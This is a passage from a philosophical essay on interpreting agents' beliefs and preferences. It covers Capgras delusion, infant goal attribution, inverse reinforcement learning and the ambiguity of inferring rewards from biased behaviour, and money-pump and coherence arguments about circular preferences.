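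Better evidence wouldn't settle the question, because we could know all the patient's dispositions and still have no reason to answer yes rather than no. He might still be easy to predict in familiar situations, if he always denies that the woman is his wife and always eats the dinner she cooks. New situations are harder. Suppose a neighbour tells him that Wilma is in hospital. If he believes that his wife is missing, he will rush to see her. If he believes that she is in the kitchen, he will think the neighbour has made a mistake. Saying that he is somewhere in between doesn't tell us which reaction to expect.

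### Dividing the mind into fragments

We might be able to restore such predictions by treating the patient's mind as divided. In his 1982 paper *Logic for Equivocators*, David Lewis wrote that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different parts of this inconsistent set in different situations and never on all of it at once. Philosophers call such a mind fragmented. Each fragment is a coherent body of attitudes that guides the person in some situations but not others.

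Suppose a patient calls the woman an impostor whenever anyone asks who she is, but treats her as his wife in all household matters. An interpreter can attribute two fragments to him: one active when her identity comes up, which contains the belief that she is an impostor, and one that guides him around the house, which contains the belief that she is his wife. Both contain what he knows about Wilma's habits and their children, and interpretation works as usual within each. If the neighbour mentions the hospital while the patient is laying the table for two, the patient should look puzzled and point to the kitchen, but if it comes up during an argument about who the woman is, he should reach for his coat. The interpreter could now say what the patient's attitudes are, though they would still clash by Worsnip's transparency test.

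The drawback of attributing fragments is that, with enough of them, an interpreter can explain any conduct. Suppose she observes a patient on ten occasions and notes each time whether he treats the woman as his wife or as an impostor. There are 1,024 possible records. If she attributes one belief and expects him always to act on it, only two records could fit. If she attributes two fragments and says in advance which will be active on each occasion, four could fit. Each further fragment doubles the number, so with a separate fragment for every occasion, all 1,024 could fit. She then has no basis for predicting what he will do on an eleventh occasion.

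The interpreter needs a reason to expect a particular fragment to be active on a particular occasion. If she decides afterwards which one was active, she can fit all 1,024 records with only two fragments, one for each belief, so limiting the number of fragments isn't enough.

Davidson's requirements help a little, since a belief that appears for one afternoon, with no others to support it, wouldn't count as a part of the mind in his sense. He also recognises that dividing the mind conflicts with charity, which requires the interpreter to find one consistent person if she can. But he calls the boundaries between parts "conceptual aids" to describing irrationality, and he places them wherever one attitude causes another without being a reason for it. If that is all a boundary is, it can't explain why the patient's reasons fail to connect. To explain that, we need evidence for the boundary apart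 from the conduct that led us to suppose it.

Research on face recognition provides some independent evidence of a division. People with prosopagnosia can't tell familiar faces from unfamiliar ones, but in experiments some patients' skin conductance still changed when they saw familiar ones. As Currell and colleagues explain, this suggested that people recognise faces by two routes, one conscious and one emotional. In 1990 Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young predicted that patients with Capgras would have the opposite problem. They would recognise a familiar face but lack the usual emotional response, so a wife would look right but feel like a stranger. Later experiments confirmed that their skin responses to familiar faces were reduced.

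Experimenters can measure skin conductance without interpreting anything the patient says about his wife. But the division they found is between recognising a face and responding to it emotionally, and an emotional response isn't a body of beliefs and desires. The lack of that response may explain why the idea of an impostor occurs to a patient. It doesn't explain why he accepts the idea, or why he might accept it and then do nothing about it. Many researchers attribute the acceptance to a further fault in his reasoning.

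A missing emotional response doesn't explain every case either. Seven of the 34 London patients believed that impostors had replaced people outside their families, and one of them believed this of the whole population of Great Britain. Bell, Marshall and colleagues had earlier identified 84 patients in south London, a quarter of whom misidentified people other than relatives or partners (*Uncovering Capgras delusion using a large-scale medical records database*, 2017). Strangers ought to feel unfamiliar, so a loss of familiarity can't explain why they seem like impostors. Currell and colleagues infer that, if Ellis and Young's theory applies only to familiar people, patients who misidentify only strangers should respond normally to familiar faces. This prediction would be hard to test because such patients are so rare.

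Evidence about what switches a patient from one belief to the other would help more. In 1997 William Hirstein and V. S. Ramachandran described a man who took his parents for impostors when he saw them but not when he spoke to them on the telephone. An interpreter who thinks his belief depends on whether he sees his parents or only hears them can predict what he will say the next time his mother phones, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

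Researchers could look for a boundary between speech and conduct in a similar way. While a patient is insisting that the woman at home is an impostor, they could tell him, for instance, that his wife Wilma has hurt her wrist, and then see whether he offers to carry the woman's shopping. If he never uses in one setting what he learned in the other, he probably does have two bodies of belief. If he does offer, the case for two bodies of belief is weaker, but it doesn't disappear, because Davidson allows the parts of a mind to overlap.

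## Reading goals from behaviour: infants, robots and biased agents

Infants work out what people are trying to do long before they can ask, so they have to rely on behaviour. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues tested how they do this in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). They showed infants an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. Once the infants were used to this, the experimenters removed the rectangle, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight to the large circle. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, and these infants looked longer at the jump, although they had just watched it many times and had never seen the straight path.

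To check whether a jump over empty space is simply more interesting to look at, the experimenters showed a control group the same jumps with nothing in the way from the start. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) reports that infants who see an agent move inefficiently from the start form no expectation about what it will do at test. So the first group's surprise seems to have come from having earlier seen jumps that made sense.

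Other researchers have replicated the main result with people, puppets and other shapes, both live and on video. The differences in looking time can be modest. In *Dangerous Ground*, a later study of a related question, one-year-olds watched an agent choose which of two trenches to jump. They looked for an average of 22.35 seconds when it chose the deeper trench and 17.55 seconds when it chose the shallower one.

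The 1995 title borrows Dennett's term for treating something as a rational agent. Two members of the team, Csibra and Gergely, later gave a more cautious account of the infants' achievement in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998). They suggest that infants relate an action to its outcome and to the physical obstacles, without attributing beliefs or desires to the agent. On their principle of rational action, a goal explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach that goal in the circumstances. The jump is justifiable only when a rectangle blocks the path.

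Premack and Premack found the data interesting but rejected this interpretation. In their reply, Gergely and Csibra (1997) say the Premacks agreed that the infants attributed a goal to the circle but complained that the account eliminates the category of the irrational. The complaint has some force, because if a goal can explain an action only when that action is the best means to it, nobody can pursue a goal badly. A needless jump must then serve some other goal, such as jumping for its own sake, or no goal at all.

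In a later paper, Csibra and Gergely suggest that older children keep the assumption of rationality by imagining a world in which the action would make sense, and then attributing to the agent a belief that this world is real. For example, a child can make sense of the needless jump by supposing that the circle believes the rectangle is still there. This accounts for misinformed agents, but not for an agent who can see that the path is clear and still plans badly.

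### Agents that have already acted inefficiently

If an agent has been jumping when there is no obstacle, an observer might expect it to keep doing so. Or she might attribute the jumps to something special about the old setting and expect the agent to act efficiently in a new one.

*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) tested this question with 11-month-olds using the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, six tasks designed for both infants and computer models. The infants watched at home over Zoom. In each task they saw eight short videos of a shape moving around a grid, followed by an expected and an unexpected ending. In one task the shape took sensible detours around barriers to reach an object. In another it took the same detours with no barriers there. The experimenters then changed the layout, and the shape took either an efficient path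 or an inefficient one.

In the larger of two experiments, infants looked longer when the previously efficient shape took an inefficient path (p = .008, meaning that a difference this large would be very unlikely if they had no real preference). With the previously inefficient shape, the difference was not significant (p = .119). A direct comparison of the two tasks also found no significant difference between them (p = .484), so the experiment does not show that infants stop expecting efficiency from an agent that has wasted effort. They may have expected the same efficiency from both shapes or somewhat less from the inefficient one.

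Earlier results also conflict. Stojnić and colleagues cite two experiments in which infants didn't expect a previously inefficient agent to become efficient after an obstacle disappeared, and a 2017 experiment by Shari Liu and Elizabeth Spelke in which infants did expect this when a new obstacle appeared. The benchmark's original paper had cited Liu and Spelke for the opposite finding. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that a change of surroundings may restore infants' default expectation of efficiency, and in places they write as if their own infants had shown this, but their figures don't establish it. A null result on these videos is also hard to interpret, because the infants showed no significant preference in three of the benchmark's other tasks, including one on using tools, where previous experiments had found that infants do understand the agent's actions.

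Stojnić and colleagues also tested three neural networks they had trained on thousands of the benchmark's simpler videos. The networks predicted that a previously efficient shape would stay efficient, even more strongly than the infants did, but made no such prediction about a previously inefficient one.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) summarises the benchmark's principle as the assumption that agents act efficiently "unless evidence suggests otherwise". The qualification is sensible, but it leaves open what the observer should assume instead. An agent can be inefficient in many ways, and what the observer should conclude about its goal depends on which kind of inefficiency she assumes.

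### Inferring a reward function

Machine learning researchers face the same problem when they want a robot to learn what people want by watching them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which specifies numerically what the machine should achieve, and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour.

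A robot that only copied the small circle's behaviour would keep jumping after someone removed the rectangle, whereas one that had inferred the circle's goal would go straight to that goal. Knowing the goal also lets the robot do better than the person it learned from.

To infer a reward, the observer needs a model of how the agent's goals lead to its actions. The earliest methods, from around 2000, assumed that the agent chooses the best available behaviour. Most later ones assume noisy rationality, which means that better actions are more likely but not certain. In the standard version, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βV), where V is the action's value and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. With two actions and β = 1, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the other, and 95% of the time if it is worth 3 more.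 At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach perfect rationality.

This model allows for slips, but people also repeat the same mistake. Suppose Pia sets her alarm every night for a 6 a.m. run and turns it off every morning. She discounts benefits hyperbolically, so a benefit loses value quickly over the first few hours of delay and more slowly after that. Its present value is its full value divided by 1 plus the delay in hours. A lie-in has a full value of 6 at 6 a.m., and the benefit of the run has a full value of 10 at 7 a.m.

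| | Lie-in | Run |
|---|---|---|
| At 10 p.m. the night before | 6/9 = 0.67 | 10/10 = 1 |
| At 6 a.m. | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 |

Pia prefers the run at night but the lie-in by morning. An observer who assumes that she is noisily rational and does not discount sees ten choices for running and ten against, and infers that she is indifferent. This observer will then expect Pia to leave the alarm off about half the time, but she always sets it. An observer who knows how Pia discounts can explain all twenty choices and infer that she values the run more.

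Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman studied cases like this in two papers from 2015 and 2016, including *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They used Bayesian inference to estimate an agent's preferences together with its biases, such as hyperbolic discounting and short-sighted planning, rather than fixing the biases in advance. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) credit them with showing that the noisy model can fail because people's errors are systematic.

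But an observer who estimates biases and preferences together has to start with a list of possible biases. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what she could infer without such a list, if she considered any possible connection between what an agent wants and what it does.

### A planner and a reward

They describe an agent by its policy, which specifies what it does in every situation. They then split the policy into a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's intelligence and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the agent if together they produce its policy.

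To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy. She can predict what it will do in every situation, so she would learn nothing more by watching it for longer.

Even so, every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any policy, we can define a planner that ignores the reward function it receives and always produces that policy, so pairing this planner with any reward function yields the same behaviour.

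The small circle is a convenient example because it has only two actions, jumping and going straight. Suppose it jumps when there is a rectangle in the way and goes straight when there isn't. This table gives the rewards for each action in each situation, and all five rows fit what the circle does.

| What the circle wants | How it chooses | Jump, blocked | Straight, blocked | Jump, clear | Straight, clear |
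|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To reach the large circle with little effort | Takes the best action | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Nothing | Does the same whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To do exactly what it does | Takes the best action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Not to do what it does | Takes the worst action | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The opposite of the top row | Takes the worst action | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |

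The top row is the ordinary interpretation. The next three are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which exist for any agent. One attributes all the behaviour to the planner and leaves the agent wanting nothing. Another attributes it all to the reward, so that the agent wants to do exactly what it does and never makes a mistake. This is one way of showing that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The third reverses both parts of that pair, so that the agent always does what it least wants to do. The bottom row reverses both parts of the ordinary interpretation, so that the circle wants to keep away from the large circle and fails every time.

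These interpretations imply different ways to help. Moving the large circle closer would help the small one if the top row is right, but make things worse if the bottom row is right. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that whatever a helper does without knowing the reward function, there is some reward function on which the resulting loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

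Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are less troubling. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. An observer who has only seen the circle jump over a rectangle can't tell whether it likes jumping or wants to reach the large circle on the other side, but if it is rational, she can find out by removing the rectangle. If she can't assume that it is rational, this test is inconclusive, because a circle that keeps jumping may like jumping, or it may want to reach the large circle and be bad at planning.

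The rival interpretations in Lewis's and Williams's bubble cases all assumed that the agent was rational and differed over what it believed and liked. Armstrong and Mindermann leave the agent's rationality open as well, so their observer can assume even less about the agent.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

A natural response is that four of the five rows are silly and an observer should prefer the simplest explanation. This works for many similar problems. For example, infinitely many possible laws of nature fit any finite set of observations, and scientists choose among them largely by preferring simple ones.

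Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The usual way of converting length into probability halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit. They then argue in two steps that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest available.

For any compatible pair, we can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward function, which takes only a little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. We can also build each degenerate pair by adding a little code to the policy. To get the planner that ignores rewards, we write down the policy and add an instruction to disregard the input. To get the reward for doing exactly what the agent does, we instead add an instruction to give 1 point for following the policy and 0 for anything else.

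Suppose that the shortest program for a person's behaviour is a million bits long and that these additions take 100 bits. The degenerate pairs are then about 1,000,100 bits long, and no account of the behaviour can be much shorter. If a sensible account needs 10,000 bits on top of the million to say which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, its prior probability is lower than theirs by a factor of 2 to the power of 9,900.

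Simplicity doesn't separate a sensible pair from its opposite either, because a program that looks for the largest number is about as long as one that looks for the smallest. The theorem shows only that the two lengths differ by at most a small constant. Each extra bit halves the probability, so even a small difference could matter a good deal, but there is no reason to think it would usually favour the truth.

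Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. We could penalise slow programs as well as long ones, but the planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy. We could require a simple reward function, but nothing is simpler than a reward of zero everywhere. We could require a simple planner, but "take the action with the highest reward" is very simple. And if we require the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated, a combination that uses one degenerate pair in half of the situations and another in the rest still qualifies.

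The weakest step is the claim that a sensible account is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and give mostly informal reasons for it. A full account of someone's biases has to say how strong each one is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include facts like these and say which price the person really thinks is right. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and if the answer depends on who is judging, behaviour alone can't settle it. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a famous puzzle concerning gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

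This argument is more persuasive about the fine details than about the broad outline. Perhaps the shortest program for a person's behaviour works by representing some goals and planning for them, since that may be roughly what brains do. Separating the goals from the planning would then make the program hardly any longer than a degenerate pair. The sensible account would be only about as short as the others, so simplicity still wouldn't pick it out, but it wouldn't be far longer than they are, as it is in my invented figures.

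### What the result leaves open

The argument also depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language can be long in another. One could design a language in which the character "0" stands for the true account of a person and every rival account takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as flipping a sign or applying a planner to a reward have short programs. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

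A language that favoured the true account would do so only because its designer already knew the answer or had good hunches about it. Those hunches are assumptions about people, even if they are built into the language, and the observer didn't get them from the behaviour. Choosing such a language is therefore not a way to rely on simplicity alone.

People regularly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational, and that a machine would need such assumptions too. If infants have a default expectation of efficiency, it could be an early example. Williams's rule that the correct interpretation makes the agent as reasonable as possible is a more ambitious one. Neither assumption follows from a preference for simple explanations.

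The result also concerns only what an observer can learn from behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. On this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and either could explain the call.

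We might be able to tell the two versions of Alice apart if we could read the procedure in her head. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. But we would need to know that the quantity we had found was her estimate of winning. A program might include a label for it, but neurons have no labels. Someone who looks inside an agent still has to interpret what she finds, though she has more evidence to constrain her interpretation than someone who only watches the agent play.

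### When a bias gives the agent away

Irrationality can make it harder to work out what someone wants, but Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that it can also help, provided the observer knows what kind of irrationality it is.

One of their simulations involves a driver who wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling one behind the other. She also wants to keep up her speed. The observer doesn't know how much she cares about speed, but knows it is one of four equally likely amounts. Identifying the right one would take two bits of information, since each bit halves the possibilities.

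A driver who plans seven steps ahead moves in between the two cars at all four levels of caring about speed, so an observer can't tell from her behaviour how much she cares. A driver who plans only three steps ahead does the same if she cares little about speed, but if she cares a lot, she tries to overtake the front car on the right and goes off the road. If she goes off the road at two of the four levels, seeing which of the two things she does rules out two levels and gives the observer one bit of information.

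The results match this closely. Converted to bits, Chan and colleagues' measurements show that the observer learned about 1.0 bit from the three-step driver, 0.8 bits from a driver who plans five steps ahead, and less than 0.01 bits from the seven-step driver. A gain of 0.8 bits would be expected if only one of the four amounts made the five-step driver leave the road. They also estimated the driver's priorities directly and scored each estimate by its similarity to the true priorities, with 1 as a perfect match. The score was 0.999 for the three-step driver and 0.35 for the seven-step driver, even though every search started from the correct answer.

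Within this range, merging is the best plan however much the seven-step driver cares about speed, so she will merge regardless if she is competent. An observer therefore can't tell which of the four sets of attitudes she has, even if they are perfectly coherent. The short-sighted driver, by contrast, makes a mistake that only someone who cared a lot about speed would make.

A choice between two options is a simpler example of this. Suppose one option is worth nothing and the other is worth 1, 2 or 3. A rational agent always takes the valuable one, so we learn that she prefers it but not how strongly. A noisy agent with β = 1 takes it about 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so an observer who watches for long enough can tell the three cases apart. Chan and colleagues prove that the difference in how much the two agents reveal can be arbitrarily large. In some problems, a rational agent reveals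 nothing about her rewards and a noisy one eventually reveals everything. But the observer has to know β. If β might be 1 or 2, a rate of 88% could mean that the option is worth 2 and β is 1, or that it is worth 1 and β is 2.

To see how widely this holds, Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of bias. A rational agent judges a situation by the action that offers the best combination of immediate reward and later prospects. Each bias distorts one part of that calculation. An optimist, for instance, exaggerates the probability of good outcomes, and a short-sighted agent ignores rewards more than a few steps ahead. Another agent cares only about the most intense moment of an experience, and another feels losses more keenly than gains.

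They tested the biases in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, and each reward could take four values, giving 64 possible reward settings. The observer watched for up to 30 steps, knew the agent's exact bias, and updated her probabilities over the 64 settings perfectly.

With enough observations, seven of the eight biases made inference easier than it was with a rational agent, at one or more of the strengths tested. The exception was the bias that Chan and colleagues named after prospect theory, a leading account of how people weigh gains and losses. An agent with this bias is less sensitive to large amounts than to small ones and may count losses more heavily than gains. This bias did not make inference easier at any strength they tried. Optimism helped most. Results were similar in a small grid where the agent had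 to avoid falling through holes in the ice.

These comparisons use the strength of each bias that helped inference most, chosen after seeing the results. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder. So the study shows that a bias can be informative, but not that people's actual biases usually are. Optimism helped in these environments because it made agents take different risks depending on which reward they preferred. Whether it helps elsewhere depends on the choices people face.

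The agents in all these experiments are simulated, and Chan and colleagues give a good reason for this. To check whether an observer had correctly inferred what a real person wants, the experimenters would already have to know what she wants. Working that out from her behaviour or her own account would also require assumptions about her biases, and if those were wrong, the test could confirm a mistake. Researchers could avoid part of this problem by choosing a reward function and paying volunteers according to it, though volunteers who were bored or wanted to please the experimenter would still have other goals.

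### When the observer has the wrong bias in mind

A known bias can help the observer, but even a slightly wrong model of the agent can do a lot of harm. Chan and colleagues had the observer treat every agent as noisily rational, which is the usual assumption. This did far more damage than the biases themselves. The observer often ended up worse off than if she had learned nothing and kept treating all 64 settings as equally likely. She typically gave the true setting a probability below 1/64, because she had become confident of something false.

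In one example, the agent on the ice can go for a nearby reward or a more distant one, and heads for the nearby one. A noisily rational agent would do this only if the nearby reward was not much smaller than the distant one. The short-sighted agent does it because she can't see far enough ahead to take the distant reward into account. The observer concludes that she doesn't much care for the distant reward, when it might be the one she would value most.

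In many cases the observer only needed to know the right kind of bias, even if she was wrong about its strength. She could also use either of two models of short-sightedness, one with a fixed horizon and one with steep discounting, in place of the other and still do better than by treating the agent's mistakes as random noise. This makes the result more useful, since nobody will ever have an exact model of a person's biases. But the observer still needs a good idea of where the agent goes wrong.

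These findings are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The theorem concerns an observer who considers every possible planner and so can't learn anything about the reward from behaviour. Chan and colleagues give their observer the planner and ask how much she can then learn. An agent's systematic departures from rationality may therefore reveal its goals, but only to an observer who knows what those departures are.

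Behaviour without any pattern gives an observer no evidence of the agent's goals. If Pia tossed a coin every morning and got up only on heads, an observer who knew about the coin still couldn't tell whether she liked running, because she would do the same either way. To infer an agent's goals, an observer needs behaviour that varies with those goals in a way the observer understands. Coherent attitudes are neither necessary for this, as Pia's broken resolutions show, nor sufficient, as the far-sighted driver shows.

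One way to identify an agent's bias without already knowing its goals in the case at hand is to study the agent on tasks where its goals are not in much doubt, and then apply the results elsewhere. To learn how Pia discounts, a researcher could offer her £10 today or a larger sum next week and see how large the second sum has to be before she will wait. The researcher could then use the answer to interpret Pia's behaviour with the alarm clock, but would be assuming that Pia prefers more money to less and is as impatient about money as about sleep.

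## Maurice's circular preferences: what coherence arguments take for granted

Pia changes her mind every morning, but an observer who knows her bias can still work out what she wants. Coherence arguments are instead meant to show that people whose preferences don't fit together lose by their own standards. John Broome's 1991 book *Weighing Goods* contains a case where it is hard to say whether someone has lost anything.

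Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, adds that Maurice doesn't think choosing Rome over the mountains is cowardly, because he regards it as cultured.

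A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Most decision theorists treat transitivity as one of the least controversial requirements of rationality, and Maurice seems to violate it. We can see this without knowing what home, Rome and the mountains are like, so it looks like a failure of formal coherence. Yet he has a sensible reason for each preference.

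### Three pounds poorer

Suppose Maurice plans to stay at home and a travel agent offers him a mountaineering trip for £1. He prefers the mountains, so he pays. For another £1 the agent will send him to Rome instead, and he pays again. For a third £1 the agent will cancel Rome and let him stay at home. Maurice prefers home to Rome, so he pays once more and is back where he started, £3 poorer.

Philosophers call this a money pump. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces it to a 1955 paper by J. C. C. McKinsey, Patrick Suppes and Donald Davidson, who later wrote about interpretation. Their victim, Mr S., has circular preferences among academic posts with different ranks and salaries.

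If the travel agent gives up as soon as Maurice refuses an offer, a little foresight protects him. He can see that if he accepts Rome, he will then pay to go home and end up there £3 poorer. He prefers mountaineering to that, so he refuses the second offer and goes mountaineering, having paid £1 for something he prefers to staying at home.

A more persistent agent can still exploit him. Suppose the agent will make exactly three offers, whether or not Maurice accepts the earlier ones, and will always offer whatever Maurice prefers to his current plan. Maurice knows that he will accept the third offer, whatever his plan is by then. So when the second offer comes, he can see that refusing it will leave him one step further round the circle and accepting it will leave him two steps further. He prefers the place two steps on, so he will accept. If he accepts the first offer, then, he will end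 up at home £3 poorer. If he refuses it, he will accept the next two and end up in Rome £2 poorer. He prefers home, so he accepts. He could have stayed at home without paying anything by refusing all three offers, but he can't count on himself to do that.

The weak point in this reasoning is that Maurice has to assume he would behave rationally after refusing the first offer, even though refusing it would be irrational by his own standards. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, find that assumption implausible and propose a money pump that avoids it.

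Maurice could also decide at the outset to refuse every swap, and stick to that plan. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) grants that nobody can exploit such a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because it applies to each action separately. The drawback of being resolute is that Maurice must turn down a swap that he would prefer to accept at the time.

### Two ways of staying at home

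Maurice can reply that his preferences never went round in a circle. Staying at home after refusing the mountains makes him a coward, and staying at home after refusing Rome doesn't. If these are different outcomes, he has four to rank:

home, having refused Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home, having refused the mountains

This ranking is transitive, with staying at home at both the top and the bottom. When the travel agent first called, staying at home would have meant refusing the mountains, but by the end it meant refusing Rome. On this description, Maurice paid £3 to move from the bottom of his ranking to the top, which may have been worth the money. He might think, though, that swapping the mountains for Rome and then Rome for home is still cowardly, in which case he should have refused the last swap.

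Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a more familiar example. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back ends up where she started with less money. The airline hasn't tricked her, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris and then come home.

Economists and philosophers often defend apparently circular preferences by describing the outcomes more finely. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, repeats an example from Amartya Sen. A guest takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. But offered a big apple and a small one, she takes the small one, because her host will have to eat whatever she leaves. Her preferences are no longer circular once the descriptions of the outcomes include politeness.

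But the same defence works for anybody. Filipović imagines Herb, who is buying shares in a car maker and wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He explains that he hates Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are transitive too. If we can always split an option into different outcomes according to its alternative, we can remove any circle, and the rule against circular preferences forbids nothing.

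Broome concludes that two outcomes should count as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also considers letting people distinguish outcomes however they like, but requiring them to be indifferent when the difference doesn't justify a preference. He regards this as essentially the same condition. If staying at home really would be cowardly, that makes it worse, so Maurice may treat it as a separate outcome. Herb may not distinguish outcomes by the name of the company he turned down, because the name doesn't affect his return.

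To apply this limit, we have to know something about cowardice and shares. The rule against circular preferences is formal, but whether Maurice breaks it depends on a substantive judgement about whether the differences he cites support his preferences.

Such judgements can be difficult. In Filipović's variation, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one. This feeling affects only the choice between home and the mountains, so it could produce the same circle. Filipović suspects that Broome would not accept silliness as a justification, but isn't sure. If silliness does count, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of Fiat doesn't, since both are unpleasant feelings that arise only with a particular alternative.

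### A Humean reply

David Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Broome's 1993 chapter *Can a Humean be moderate?* distinguishes two kinds of Humean. Extreme Humeans think no preference or pattern of preferences is irrational. Moderate Humeans think some patterns are irrational, though no single preference is. Broome argues that the moderate position collapses into the extreme one. A moderate Humean can't say that Herb must be indifferent between two ways of holding Fiat shares, because that would condemn a particular preference. She therefore can't stop him from redescribing his options, and her rule about patterns ends up permitting any pattern.

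In 1996, James Dreier defended moderate Humeans with a test. We ask Maurice whether he would prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face this choice, because being able to go mountaineering would make staying at home cowardly, but he can consider it. If he would rather be at home, his four-place ranking is consistent and cowardice explains the apparent circle. If he would still rather go mountaineering, or if he had simply failed to notice the circle, his preferences are irrational, so the rule against circles does exclude some preferences.

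Filipović objects that Herb could pass this test, since he may well prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen when he thinks about it. Mamou objects that sensible people can also fail it. His example, Mauricette, has the same circular preferences as Maurice but for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. She prefers home to Rome because in Rome she would be homesick, knowing that she could have stayed at home. Her preferences have nothing to do with cowardice, so staying at home without cowardice still appeals to her less than mountaineering. As Mamou says, Dreier could respond by testing every such comparison, including Rome with and without the homesickness, but then people would have to examine a great many imaginary choices before they could claim to be rational.

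Mauricette is a problem only if we ask her Maurice's question. If we ask about the feature she mentions, she probably passes. In Herb's case, we know that his only objective is a high return, and both ways of holding Fiat shares give the same return, so by his own standards he should be indifferent between them. A Humean can criticise him for preferring one without judging which preferences are reasonable. If Herb insists that he cares which company he turned down, and he accepts lower returns to get his way, then returns were never his only objective. His preferences are then peculiar, like those of the man who doesn't care about Tuesdays, but they don't clash.

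Mamou's own solution is similar. He thinks decision theory presupposes a description of the options that includes everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory is needed to find this description. Filipović replies that if the agent's interests determine what is relevant, almost any preferences will turn out to be transitive.

That would follow if people could choose their interests to suit their defence, but an interpreter doesn't have to let them. She needs an account of what Maurice cares about that also fits the rest of his life, including choices that have nothing to do with travel. To find one, she has to presume something about what people are likely to care about, for the reasons Lewis and Williams gave. So even a Humean who keeps substantive judgements out of her requirements on preferences needs them to decide what Maurice's preferences are.

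*Rational choice* looks for constraints on ends in another way. Its definition requires that if a series of choices could lead you to an outcome, you must also be willing to choose that outcome directly from everything the series could have led to. Maurice can end up at home £3 poorer, which he would never choose when he could be at home for free. He therefore fails the requirement, whatever his reasons. But this conclusion assumes that, apart from the lost £3, being at home at the end is the same outcome as being at home at the start.

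Filipović prefers to give up redescription and accept that transitivity is required in some areas of life but not in others. This would work well for money and goods that people freely exchange. A currency dealer who trades dollars for euros, euros for yen and yen for fewer dollars can't justify the trades by saying that keeping the dollars would have been cowardly.

### What the theorems prove

Elliott Thornley went through a group of mathematical results in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and found that none of them proves that an agent must maximise expected utility or suffer avoidable losses, although they are often cited alongside money pumps as if they did. Maximising expected utility means choosing whatever has the highest probability-weighted average on a single scale of value.

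| Result | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Known probabilities and preferences among gambles | We can represent the agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms |
| Savage's theorem | Preferences among gambles, without known probabilities | The same for a different set of axioms, with the agent's probabilities derived from its preferences |
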